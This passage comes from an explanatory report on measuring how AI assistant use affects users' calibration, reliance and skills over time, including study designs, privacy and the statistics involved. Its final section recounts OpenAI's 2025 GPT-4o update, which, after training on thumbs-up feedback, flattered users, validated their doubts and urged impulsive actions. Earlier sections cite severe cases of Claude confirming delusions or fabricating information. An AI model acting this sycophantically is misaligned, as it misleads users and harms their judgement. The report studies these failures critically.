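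The outside groups had trouble testing their questions. Anthropic's own researchers reword theirs many times over several weeks, because a badly phrased question can put conversations in the wrong category. The outside groups would have needed a new privacy review each time, so they practised on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read freely. WildChat has more casual and creative conversations than Claude does, and some questions that had worked well on it gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had caused errors.

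The Stanford group's checks were also limited. For each question, Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with a Claude model's. At first the model matched their labels 56% of the time. They reworded the questions until it matched on all ten conversations, but this doesn't show how accurate it would be on conversations they hadn't used to improve the wording. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be consistent with a true accuracy of about 70%.

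METR checked one kind of label against real outcomes. It had Claude estimate how long coding tasks would have taken without AI, and compared such estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated, which is encouraging, but estimates that were always double the real times would also be correlated with them.

Early results from Oxford suggest that pushback is a poor measure of how well users catch errors. Users pushed back more in conversations where Claude refused a request or disagreed with them. A count of pushback would therefore include people who disliked a correct answer as well as people who had spotted a wrong one.

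The pilot excluded Anthropic's business customers, so the bookkeeper would not appear in the data if she used her firm's account.

### Serious work and how users treat it

Shao and colleagues used a tool to rate how much was at stake in each task people gave Claude, based on how hard a mistake would be to undo, who would see the result and how much damage an error could do. A client email that needs careful wording would count as consequential, and a contract with legal liability as high-stakes.

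Of the conversations with a task to rate, 44% were consequential and another 12% were high-stakes. The finding that people delegate consequential work in over half of conversations comes from these figures. But 34% of all conversations had no task to rate, so consequential and high-stakes conversations together made up about 37% of the whole sample. Legal and financial guidance had the highest stakes of any subject, with about 24% of its conversations rated high-stakes.

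Users can delegate serious work to Claude without over-relying on it if Claude does the work well or they check it. A well-calibrated user should check more carefully when a mistake would do more harm, and the records show some sign of this. From the least to the most serious tasks, the share of conversations in which users mainly accepted the output as it was fell from 21% to 13%, and the average conversation length rose from 6.5 turns to 12.4.

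The pattern changes in high-stakes conversations, however. Users mainly reworked Claude's output in 52% of them, compared with 60% of consequential ones, while the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. In their results, Shao and colleagues say that users examine high-stakes output most closely before relying on it, but in their conclusion they worry that human oversight may be weakening where it matters most. Either could be true, since a user may ask for an explanation to test an answer or because she can't evaluate it herself.

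A user can also rework an answer without checking it. The bookkeeper, for example, could rewrite every sentence of a letter and leave the wrong deadline in place.

The sample covers only Claude's chat product. Anthropic found that in Claude Code, people make most decisions about what to do and Claude makes most decisions about how to do it, so users may check their work quite differently there.

### Distorted beliefs and regretted actions

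Sharma and colleagues used the same tool to look for harm in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The first is closest to calibration about the subject matter. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone really values or does afterwards, they measured disempowerment *potential*, the risk that a conversation leads to one of these outcomes.

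A Claude model first screened out conversations that were unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of harm. Anthropic reports the rates of severe cases in its summary of the study.

| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 |
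| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions and actions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and was below 1% in those about software development.

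The figures count conversations, not people, so the roughly 1,150 severe cases of distorted belief could involve that many users or a much smaller number who kept coming back.

The rates are also less certain than they look. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. But the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated just 1 in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the reported cases of distorted belief. The researchers caution against treating their figures as precise.

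The study can also miss ordinary factual errors. Suppose Claude tells the bookkeeper a false rule about payroll tax, and she believes it. The model that rates the conversation has no independent record of the rule and may have the same gap in its knowledge as the model that answered her, so it could rate the conversation as harmless. The study is therefore better at finding conversations that sound delusional than at finding plausible mistakes.

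Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have taken an action that conflicted with their values. Many of these users had sent a message Claude drafted, often to a partner or relative, and came back to say they regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, because users may regret something without returning to the same chat to say so.

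### What ratings and trends can show

A separate set of conversations, which users had chosen to rate, shows why a thumbs-up is poor evidence of good judgement. Users gave more favourable ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Their ratings were lower than usual when there were signs that they had acted against their values, but users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave favourable ratings. Unlike someone who knows that a message went badly, a person who still believes something false has no reason to give a low rating. If an assistant made its users worse calibrated without their noticing, its ratings might not fall.

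Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues also used rated conversations to look for a trend. In a sample of over 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, particularly from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Topics like relationships became more common over the same period, but this can't explain the whole increase, because the share also rose within those topics.

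The increase still doesn't show that users' judgement got worse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have potential for harm, and 400 are complaints that Claude failed at some basic task. If a better model removes 300 of the complaints, the share with potential for harm rises from 5% to about 7%, even though there are still 50 of them. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The increase began at about the time Anthropic released new models, but it was gradual, so the releases alone are unlikely to explain it.

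The study also did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so a rising share could come from new users with more personal problems, even if existing users had not changed. Anthropic says future work could include interviews, randomised trials and analysis of several sessions per person.

### Do longer-standing users do better?

Anthropic (2026) comes closest to a finding about experience in ordinary chats. It compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer ones during one week in February 2026. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, 73.1% of the longer-standing users' conversations succeeded, compared with 66.7% for newer users.

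Part of the gap comes from differences in what people ask for. In Anthropic's analysis, longer-standing users had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users before any adjustment. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 after the researchers also controlled for factors such as the model and the user's country.

PPC Land reports that longer-standing users were 8.7 percentage points less likely to hand Claude a whole task with little further input, and 3.6 points more likely to build on its output over several turns. In Claude Code, by contrast, experienced users gave Claude more freedom to act without approval.

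Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better through practice. But its data include only people who were still using Claude, so the gap in success between longer-term and newer users could also come from who stays. Suppose 1,000 people sign up. Half succeed in 77% of their conversations, perhaps because they write clear instructions, the other half succeed in 57%, and nobody improves. After six months, 400 of the first group remain but only 100 of the second, who have had less reason to continue. The average success rate across users has then risen from 67% to 73%.

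| | More successful users | Less successful users | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At sign-up | 500 | 500 | 67% |
| Six months later | 400 | 100 | 73% |

This is almost exactly the gap that Anthropic found. Its adjustments would remove the part due to different tasks, but two people with the same task can still differ in how clearly they write or how much they already know about it. People who signed up early may also have been more technical from the start. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and expects to separate them from learning more cleanly over time. To do so, it would have to compare each person's later success with their early success and account for those who left.

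Anthropic (2026) measures the success rate, among other things, by asking Claude set questions about transcripts. If the bookkeeper thanks Claude for a wrong answer and leaves, Claude may count the conversation as a success. Even a real improvement in success need not mean better calibration. She may have learned to ask clearer questions, so that more of the answers are right, while she still accepts just as many of the wrong ones.

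### Following one learner

OpenAI has designed a system that would follow the same people over time. It is testing its Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite in the Estonian trial described earlier. The suite has five parts:

- Instructions to the model change how it teaches, for example to make it fit a particular teaching method.
- Classifiers find "learning moments" in conversations without names attached, and label features such as engagement and the correction of errors.
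- Graders score each of those moments on whether the learner achieved their goal and whether the exchange followed good teaching practice.
- Longitudinal graders track how one learner's conversations change, including how long they persist and how they plan and monitor their own work. The suite can also combine these results for whole groups of students.
- Standard tests from outside organisations measure abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory. Students take them in ChatGPT before, during and after their period of access.

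Unlike the comparison of new and old Claude users, the longitudinal graders would let OpenAI compare a student's work in May with the same student's work in January. Weaker students leaving in between could not explain a difference. OpenAI would still have to find out what happened to those who left, and allow for changes in the model and in the difficulty of the schoolwork.

The graders score how students go about their work. OpenAI wants to track metacognition, among other abilities, and describes it as how often and how well learners plan, reflect and monitor their approach to studying. A student who writes "let me check that" in every chat would show plenty of monitoring, even if she never found a mistake. To measure her calibration, OpenAI would have to compare her estimates with what turned out to be right.

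The first part of the suite could also distort the results of the fourth, much as the guided tutor's rules shaped how students in Turkey used it. If OpenAI tells the model to ask students to explain their reasoning, the students' chats will contain more reasoning even if their habits haven't changed.

The standard tests avoid this problem because their scores don't depend on how a model interprets a chat. A fall in scores over months of use could be an early sign of deskilling, especially if students without access didn't show one. But the tests measure general abilities, and a student's critical thinking could improve while she still trusts ChatGPT too much about history. Students also take the tests in ChatGPT, so the scores measure unassisted performance only if OpenAI makes sure ChatGPT doesn't help them.

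Where schools agree to share exam marks, classroom observations or attendance, the suite can include them to fill some of the gaps. Exam marks are the most useful for calibration because OpenAI could compare them with students' own predictions.

### Privacy and the same user over time

Following individuals makes privacy harder to protect. In the pilot, each study drew its own random sample from a limited period. Anthropic argues that nobody could identify a user by combining several studies, because each covers different conversations. It says it would have to revisit this argument if it ran several studies on one sample or supported research that follows people over time.

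A person's chat history can identify them more easily than a single chat can. Thousands of people may ask about payroll tax in a given month, but very few will ask about payroll tax in January, a rare illness in March and a move to a particular village in May. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's published results and failed. This is good evidence that grouped results from separate samples protect privacy, but it doesn't show that months of linked records would be equally safe.

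A lab could reduce the risk by calculating each person's change internally and publishing only averages for large groups. Anthropic (2026) handled individual data similarly for a survey it launched in April 2026. It matched the answers of about 9,700 people to as many as 20 of each person's recent sessions and reported only patterns across groups.

In the survey, 68% of people said they learned more with AI. Those who most often handed over whole tasks were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic points out that this doesn't rule out a loss of skill, since people may feel they are learning while their abilities decline.

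One question came close to measuring calibration about the assistant. It asked people what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. People who delegated more gave higher estimates. They may have learned from experience what Claude can do, or they may have delegated more because they already thought highly of it. Anthropic found that the estimates were generally higher than the share of each occupation's work that people already do with Claude, but usage doesn't show how well Claude does the work. To find out whether the estimates were accurate, Anthropic would have to give Claude a sample of the same people's work and have someone mark the results.

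## What would a sound longitudinal study measure?

A sound study would follow the same people from their first month with an assistant to at least their sixth, and compare them with similar people who had different access to it. The researchers would need to know which answers were wrong, what the users did with them, and what the users believed about the assistant and themselves. They would also need to measure these things the same way each time, or they could mistake a change in the test for a change in the users.

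### Five measures to repeat

| Measure | How to collect it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct and of incorrect output | Experts mark a sample of answers, and researchers see which ones the user kept | Put a warning on every answer so that users reject more of everything, then report only the errors |
| Estimated and actual accuracy, by type of task | Users say how many of 20 answers on a task would be right, and experts mark a sample | Show users the accuracy figure just before asking |
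| Checking in proportion to risk | Compare checking where errors are likely or costly with checking elsewhere | Open sources automatically and count that as checking |
| Predicted and actual performance, with and without the assistant | Users predict their test scores | Make the test so easy that everyone expects full marks and gets them |
| Unassisted performance | Users do new tasks without AI | Reuse tasks they have practised, or leave out people who quit |

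A product team can game one of these scores without acting in bad faith. If its managers watch the score, the team will try out changes and keep the ones that raise it, regardless of why the score went up.

Researchers need both halves of the first measure, because a user who rejects everything accepts no errors. With both, they can calculate *d′* and the acceptance threshold, as described earlier. Deciding what counts as acceptance is harder. The bookkeeper may copy a letter from the chat and correct the deadline before she sends it, so researchers should compare the assistant's draft with the letter the client received. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest plotting how often users rely on answers against how often those answers are correct.

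Users have to estimate accuracy separately for each kind of task. Suppose the bookkeeper thinks the assistant is right 90% of the time on both formulas and payroll, but it is right 98% of the time on formulas and 82% on payroll. If she asks about both equally often, her estimate matches the assistant's overall accuracy, even though it is 8 points too low for formulas and 8 points too high for payroll.

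*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out a protocol for testing what people retain after checking claims with an AI's help. Trattner advises researchers to measure confidence by asking for the probability that an answer is right, and to explain how they will score it. A slider that runs from "guessing" to "certain" doesn't measure probability, so researchers can't use it to show that someone is overconfident.

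For the third measure, risk is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose the bookkeeper checks 10% of answers about formulas and 40% of answers about payroll in month 1, but 10% of both in month 6. She has stopped checking the riskier answers more often. Product logs wouldn't record a call to the tax office, so some users would have to keep a diary or record their screens. Asking people how often they expect to check is unlikely to work. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people used AI more often than they had predicted, and they may misjudge their checking just as badly.

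*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) offers a model for the fourth measure. Its 704 participants predicted their scores on a six-question test. On average, people in every group underestimated their scores, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group that had AI and no other help. The differences between groups could be due to chance. The researchers also examined whether people felt surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. They could calculate this for only 401 participants, because the others got every question right or every question wrong. A longitudinal study would need a longer test with a mix of easy and hard questions. It should also reward high scores as well as accurate predictions, or participants could predict zero and deliberately answer every question wrong.

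The fifth measure is necessary because measures of trust and reliance can miss a loss of independent judgement, as *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* argues. People's performance with AI is a poor substitute for a test without it. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used people's speed while AI was available to predict their speed without it. For those who had used the AI, the prediction was too high by an average of 0.22 correct answers a minute, or about 6%.

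Researchers also have to decide what "unassisted" means. The test resembles a day when the assistant is down if the bookkeeper can still search the tax authority's website, and an exam if she can't. Trattner points out that the two versions measure different abilities, so the rule has to stay the same across tests.

### The same users in month 1 and month 6

Suppose a group of users asks 10,000 questions in month 1 and another 10,000 in month 6, after the developer has released a better model. These results are invented.

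| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers from the model | 8,000 (80%) | 9,500 (95%) |
| Right answers accepted | 6,400 (80% of them) | 9,025 (95% of them) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 1,000 (50% of them) | 385 (77% of them) |
| Wrong answers caught | 1,000 (50% of them) | 115 (23% of them) |
| Accepted errors, as a share of all answers | 10% | 3.9% |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 0.84 | 0.91 |
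| Acceptance threshold, *c* | −0.42 | −1.19 |

Far fewer errors now get into the users' work, but users catch less than a quarter of the model's mistakes, down from half. They tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. The main change is that they accept answers much more readily.

If the users had kept their month 1 habits with the month 6 model, they would have accepted 250 wrong answers and 7,600 right ones. Comparing this with what they actually accepted in month 6 separates the change in their habits from the improvement in the model. With their new habits, they accepted 135 more wrong answers but also 1,425 more right ones, or between ten and eleven more right answers for each additional wrong one. The new habits are therefore better unless accepting a wrong answer does more than about ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A wrong answer might do that much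 harm in a payroll filing, but probably not in the wording of a reminder.

The new habits would be more dangerous with a less accurate model. If the users moved to an assistant that was right only 80% of the time and kept accepting 77% of its wrong answers, 15.4% of all answers would be both wrong and accepted, compared with 10% in month 1. The same could happen within one product on subjects where the new model is no better than the old one.

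A single number therefore can't show whether these users are better or worse off. It would have to weight each error by how serious it is, and the right weight differs between tasks, and between the bookkeeper and her clients. The table also leaves out what the users believe. It would look the same whether they think the month 6 model is right 95% of the time, which would make them well calibrated about it overall, or 99% of the time, which would not.

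Psychologists have found a similar pattern among people who look for rare things, such as tumours in scans or weapons in luggage. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from everything else did not clearly change. In most of the studies, the rare targets appeared 2–5% of the time, close to the error rate in month 6.

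Researchers should expect users to catch a smaller share of errors as a model improves, even if they are no lazier than before. The true shift may be smaller than the studies suggest, because reading an answer about payroll is different from searching an X-ray, and the smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people were told after each attempt whether they had been right, probably because the feedback taught them how rare the targets were. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback helped people judge an advisor. With a very accurate assistant, however, feedback might also lead users to miss more of its few errors.

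### Which trust measures detect change?

Researchers have to ask users about their trust, and some ways of asking detect change better than others. *Measuring Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Wettstein, Wambsganss and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods with 228 people who made stock-market investments with a simulated AI. Full questionnaires detected changes in trust, but single-question ratings did not. Trust games, in which people show trust by what they stake, tracked changes in reliance instead. A company that shows users one pop-up question about trust each month could therefore miss changes in their trust.

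Ratings of single answers may reveal more than ratings of the whole system. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK assessed an AI's verdicts on 15 images of skin lesions, with a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of its predictions. Some participants first learned that slightly blurring or rotating an image could greatly change the verdict. This affected how closely their ratings of individual verdicts matched the AI's performance, but had no reliable effect on how closely their ratings of the whole system did.

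Participants' ratings did not get closer to the AI's performance over the 15 cases, perhaps because nobody told them the true diagnoses. They struggled to separate their trust in a verdict from its trustworthiness or its likely accuracy, so survey questions about all three may get much the same answer. The set of cases a person saw explained far more of the variation than what the researchers had told them beforehand, so a longitudinal study would need a similar mix of cases in its month 1 and month 6 tests.

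Even with a sensitive measure of trust, researchers can't judge calibration unless they also know how accurate the assistant is. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial of personalised chatbots, participants in every group found the chatbot more competent from one session to the next. They may have been learning what it could do, or just getting used to it.

### Isolating the product's effect

Over six months the bookkeeper gains experience, takes on new clients and reads about AI in the news. Researchers can use several kinds of comparison to find out how much of any change comes from the assistant.

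| Design | Who or what researchers compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout group | People with the product and people randomly assigned not to get it | People without one assistant can use another |
| Randomised feature | Users of two versions of the product | Shows the effect of the feature, not of the whole product |
| Paid abstention | Users who stop for weeks and users who stop for a day | Shows the effect of a break, not of the months before it |
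| Outage | Performance when the assistant fails and when it works | Outages are short and may not be random |
| Model release | Users before and after, or with early and late access | Users may change for other reasons at the same time |

#### Holdout groups and randomised features

Comparing users with a holdout group is the most direct test, but the result depends on what the holdout group does instead of using the AI. Trattner imagines three groups who later take the same test without AI. People who practised with AI get 70% right, people who practised without it also get 70%, and people who didn't practise get 60%. The AI users learned something, but no more than they would have learned by practising without AI. The most informative comparison for the bookkeeper would be with people who do the same accounts without an assistant.

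Keeping such a group away from AI for six months is difficult, since Shen and Tamkin had trouble doing so even for about an hour. A software company could instead delay access for randomly chosen client firms, so that everyone in an office had the same tools. The study would need many firms, because people in the same firm tend to resemble each other.

Companies can randomise a single feature much more easily. One version of the bookkeeper's assistant might show how confident it is, or ask for her own answer first. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a similar trial with 1,400 American adults. Three groups discussed personal problems with an AI in 12 sessions over three weeks. The AI flattered one group, challenged another and was neutral with the third. A fourth group had no AI and only filled in the surveys at the start and end.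 The first three groups can be fairly compared with each other, but any difference from the fourth could come from having spent 12 sessions thinking about a personal problem rather than from the AI.

Some effects of a new feature wear off. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment with about 300,000 users in each group, in which one group saw a special page about changes after an update. That group's page views were 3.1% lower in the first week, but by the end of the third week there was no clear difference. A confidence display might likewise make users check answers more for a week, until they stop noticing it, so a short test could overstate its lasting effect.

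#### Paid abstention

Researchers can also pay people who already use AI to stop for a while. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that such trials will become more necessary as people who don't use AI become harder to find. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. To be eligible, people had to already use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and be willing to stop for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and detected any messages sent from participants' ChatGPT accounts, even from another device.

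The control group gave up AI for one day, rather than not at all, partly to keep dropout rates similar between the two groups. But 86% of the 14-day group finished the trial, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Among those who finished, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group followed the rules.

The trial measured loneliness and social life but not calibration. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. Two weeks after the break, that group also reported feeling 0.18 standard deviations more competent, but Zhao and colleagues did not test whether its members were more competent.

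A study of calibration could use the same design and add tests of unassisted work before the break, at the end of it and two weeks later. If the 14-day group's scores rose more than the control group's, that would suggest that recent AI use had been lowering them. If they didn't, the users might still have lost skills, because an ability that faded over six months could take longer than two weeks to return. The design also excludes anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, and those people may depend on it most.

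#### Outages and model releases

An outage removes the assistant without anyone having to volunteer. *The Economics of Generative AI* treats outages as a natural experiment in the customer-support study described earlier. Agents kept some of their gains when the AI went down. This benefit grew with months of exposure, and appeared among agents who had followed the AI's suggestions closely but not among those who had often ignored them.

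The outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, and the researchers could measure only how long each chat took, not whether the agent had solved the customer's problem. Customers who wrote in during an outage may also have had different problems from other customers. Tsipursky considers this evidence suggestive, but weaker than a randomised long-term test of retained skill.

A company could simulate brief outages by asking users, at random moments, to do a low-risk task without the assistant. The order of assisted and unassisted tasks also has to be random. Trattner describes a study in which people judged four claims with an AI's help and then four without. Accuracy fell by 19 percentage points in one group and 28 in another, but fatigue or practice could have affected the later answers. Even with a random order, the difference would show only how much the assistant was helping at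 the time, because someone who has learned a great deal from an assistant may still do better with it.

A model release changes the assistant's accuracy on a known date, so researchers can measure how quickly users adjust their estimates of that accuracy and how much they check. If the company gives the new model to randomly chosen users a few weeks early, it can compare them with those still waiting. The comparison is weaker if people choose when to start using AI. Trattner cites a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and estimated that adopting AI raised their homework scores and lowered their exam scores. Such estimates typically assume that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in the same way.

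Comparing one group before and after a change is weaker still, as the Polish colonoscopy study showed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives another reason for doubt: an earlier randomised trial found no benefit from the same class of software. If the software barely helped the doctors, it is harder to see why they would have come to depend on it.

### Dropout, practice effects and updates

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they can become less comparable as people drop out. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI completed a first survey, and only 439 (37%) completed another about a year later. Those 439 included 108 people who had given up chatbots. A study of calibration should also keep track of people who stop using the product, and pay participants to take the final tests whether or not they still use it.

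Even modest dropout can hide a small effect. Suppose 80% of a group stays, and those people accept 55% of wrong answers. The true figure for the whole group could be anywhere from 44%, if everyone who left would have rejected every wrong answer, to 64%, if they would have accepted every one. Researchers can narrow this range using what they know about the people who left, such as their earlier scores, but they have to assume that those people resemble the ones with similar scores who stayed.

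*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) warns that averages over active users can mislead when a product change affects who stays. An assistant that always asked users to give their own answer first might drive away impatient users, and the remaining users would look more careful even though no one had changed. Researchers should therefore compare everyone they assigned to each version, including people who stopped using it. This also avoids the self-selection that affects comparisons of heavy and light users.

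People can also learn from the tests themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a study that tested people in weeks 0, 2 and 4. Each time, they judged news items alone, discussed them with an AI, and then judged new items alone. Only 67 people completed the study and gave reliable data. According to Trattner, their accuracy before the AI's help did not detectably improve over the four weeks, and their accuracy on new items right after the discussion declined. But everyone used the AI, so the study can't show what effect three rounds of testing would have had alone.

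A comparison group should therefore take the same tests. Researchers also need to rotate the questions, with half of the participants answering set A in month 1 and set B in month 6, and the other half the reverse. Otherwise an easier second set would look like learning. Trattner also suggests randomly excusing some participants from the tests in the middle of a study, to see whether taking them affects the final result.

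Model updates need a similar precaution. At each stage, users could judge both archived answers from the month 1 model and answers from the current one. An update can't directly change how users judge the archived answers. But a user who has learned the new model's weaknesses may miss the old model's mistakes, so the study needs both sets. Researchers could also keep some users on the old model for six months, but only if those users agreed to go without the better one.

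### How many answers would experts have to check?

If one group accepts 50% of wrong answers and another accepts 55%, researchers need about 1,560 wrong answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, experts would have to check about 31,000 answers per group to find that many, which would take about 2,600 hours at five minutes an answer. If it is wrong 1% of the time, they would have to check about 156,000 answers per group.

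Larger changes are much easier to detect. To find the rise from 50% to 77% in the earlier example, researchers would need only about 50 wrong answers from each month. They could get these by checking roughly 250 answers in month 1 and 1,000 in month 6.

These figures hold only if every answer is independent, but a careless user tends to accept repeated errors. If each user sees ten wrong answers, and the correlation between a user's responses to them is 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from about 1,560 to almost 3,000. The questions must also vary, because showing the same mistake to a thousand people reveals little about how they handle other mistakes. Trattner recommends simulating the whole study in advance, with realistic dropout and differences between users and between questions, rather than using a standard formula.

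Another model could do some of the marking, but it might miss the same errors that users miss. Experts would still have to mark a random sample, including answers the model had passed, to find out how often this happened.

### Planted errors and consenting panels

Researchers can avoid most of this checking by planting known errors. Many countries require airports to do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes Threat Image Projection, a system that adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test, and one whose monthly score falls too low has to take more training.

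Planted errors have to resemble real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that some of the threat images planted in airport X-ray scans look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. Similarly, an invented error in a payroll answer could be easier or harder to spot than a real one. The best source of planted errors is probably the mistakes the assistant has made on similar questions.

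Planted errors also have to be rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites experiments in which people found more rare targets after bursts of frequent ones with feedback, but also raised more false alarms. If the bookkeeper gets 100 answers a month and five are wrong, replacing five correct answers with wrong ones would double the error rate and might make her warier of all the answers. Replacing only one would affect her less, but researchers would then need about 1,560 users in each group to detect a five-point difference.

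Planted errors may be more useful for measuring vigilance than for improving it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve target detection over having two people screen each case.

Planting errors in ordinary users' answers without their consent would be hard to justify. In the airport system, the fictitious gun disappears from the screen and the bag continues on its way. But a bookkeeper who received a planted error could send a client the wrong deadline before anyone corrected it, and the client would never have agreed to take part. A general clause in the terms of service would not solve this. Users who learned of the practice would also have good reason to doubt every other answer.

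A panel of volunteers is a better option. Jones and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception, and explained everything afterwards. In the Claude Code experiment described earlier, the dangerous command would not have run even if a tester had approved it. Panel members could work on practice files for imaginary clients, so that nobody would be harmed if a member accepted an error.

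Researchers would still have to decide when to reveal the planted errors. Trattner argues that they should not delay a necessary correction just to protect their data. But an immediate correction is also feedback, which could leave panel members better calibrated than ordinary users. To measure this effect, researchers could randomly assign some members to see planted errors throughout the six months and others to see them only in the last test.

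Volunteers may also differ from typical users. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, point out that long trials favour people willing to take part, and that people who know their conversations are being recorded may behave differently. Someone who expects a trap will probably read more carefully. A company could check for this by comparing members' ordinary use before and after they joined, and with that of similar users who didn't join. If members open twice as many sources in the week after joining, their test results will probably make the product look safer than it is.

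### A study of one product

For the bookkeeper's assistant, a company could recruit 1,000 new users and randomly assign 500 to the ordinary product and 500 to a version that asks for their own answer before giving tax advice. If 60% of each group stayed for six months, 300 people would remain in each. In months 1, 3 and 6, each person would judge 40 archived answers, ten of them wrong. Each group would then give 3,000 responses to wrong answers at each stage, enough to detect a five-percentage-point difference in the share of wrong answers accepted if responses are correlated as in the earlier example.

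The same sessions could include the other tests. Users would estimate the assistant's accuracy on several kinds of task, predict their own scores, and reconcile some accounts with the assistant and others without it. A third group, from firms still waiting for access, could take the unassisted tests to show how bookkeepers' skills develop without the product.

A test in which a quarter of the answers are wrong would measure how well users can find errors, but not how hard they look for them in ordinary work, where only 5% of answers are wrong. To measure that, experts would have to check a sample of real answers. Twenty answers from each of 300 users would make 6,000, of which about 300 would be wrong. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 500 hours, and would be enough to estimate the share of errors users accept to within about five percentage points.

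Before the study begins, the researchers would have to write down what counts as better, worse or unchanged on each measure. They might decide, for example, that a change of less than five points in unassisted accuracy is too small to matter. If the 95% interval for the change then ran from a loss of eight points to a gain of two, they would have to report that the study had not settled whether users kept their skills.

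## Would a lab choose to run such a study?

A company could easily afford the study of the bookkeeper's assistant. Paying 1,000 users $40 for each of three sessions, and experts $100 an hour for 500 hours of marking, would cost about $170,000 before staff time. Training a large model costs many times that. But the company would have to wait six months for the result and publish it even if it was bad. On the evidence below, a lab is more likely to run short internal tests of single features, unless its customers or the law require more.

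The outside groups in Anthropic's pilot needed about half a year, even though they only had to analyse existing conversations. Anthropic began the partnerships in February 2026. When it announced the results in August, two of the three groups were still writing up their studies. Anthropic says the pilot was slow by the standards of an AI lab and "resource intensive to run".

The product would change before a six-month study ended. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in its first year, so a six-month study of ChatGPT at that time would have spanned two or three of them. A product manager could reasonably ask what use the results would be for a version that no longer existed. The results would still show what habits users had formed and would bring to the next version, but they would arrive too late to help the manager decide whether to release it.

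### The sycophancy rollback

Companies usually decide whether to release an update using measures they can collect quickly, such as ratings and return visits. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how these measures led the company to release an update in April 2025 that it withdrew within days.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

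Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks had no test for sycophancy and did not yet include its researchers' work on emotional reliance. The company gave more weight to the test results and user feedback than to the expert testers' impressions, and released the model.

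The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

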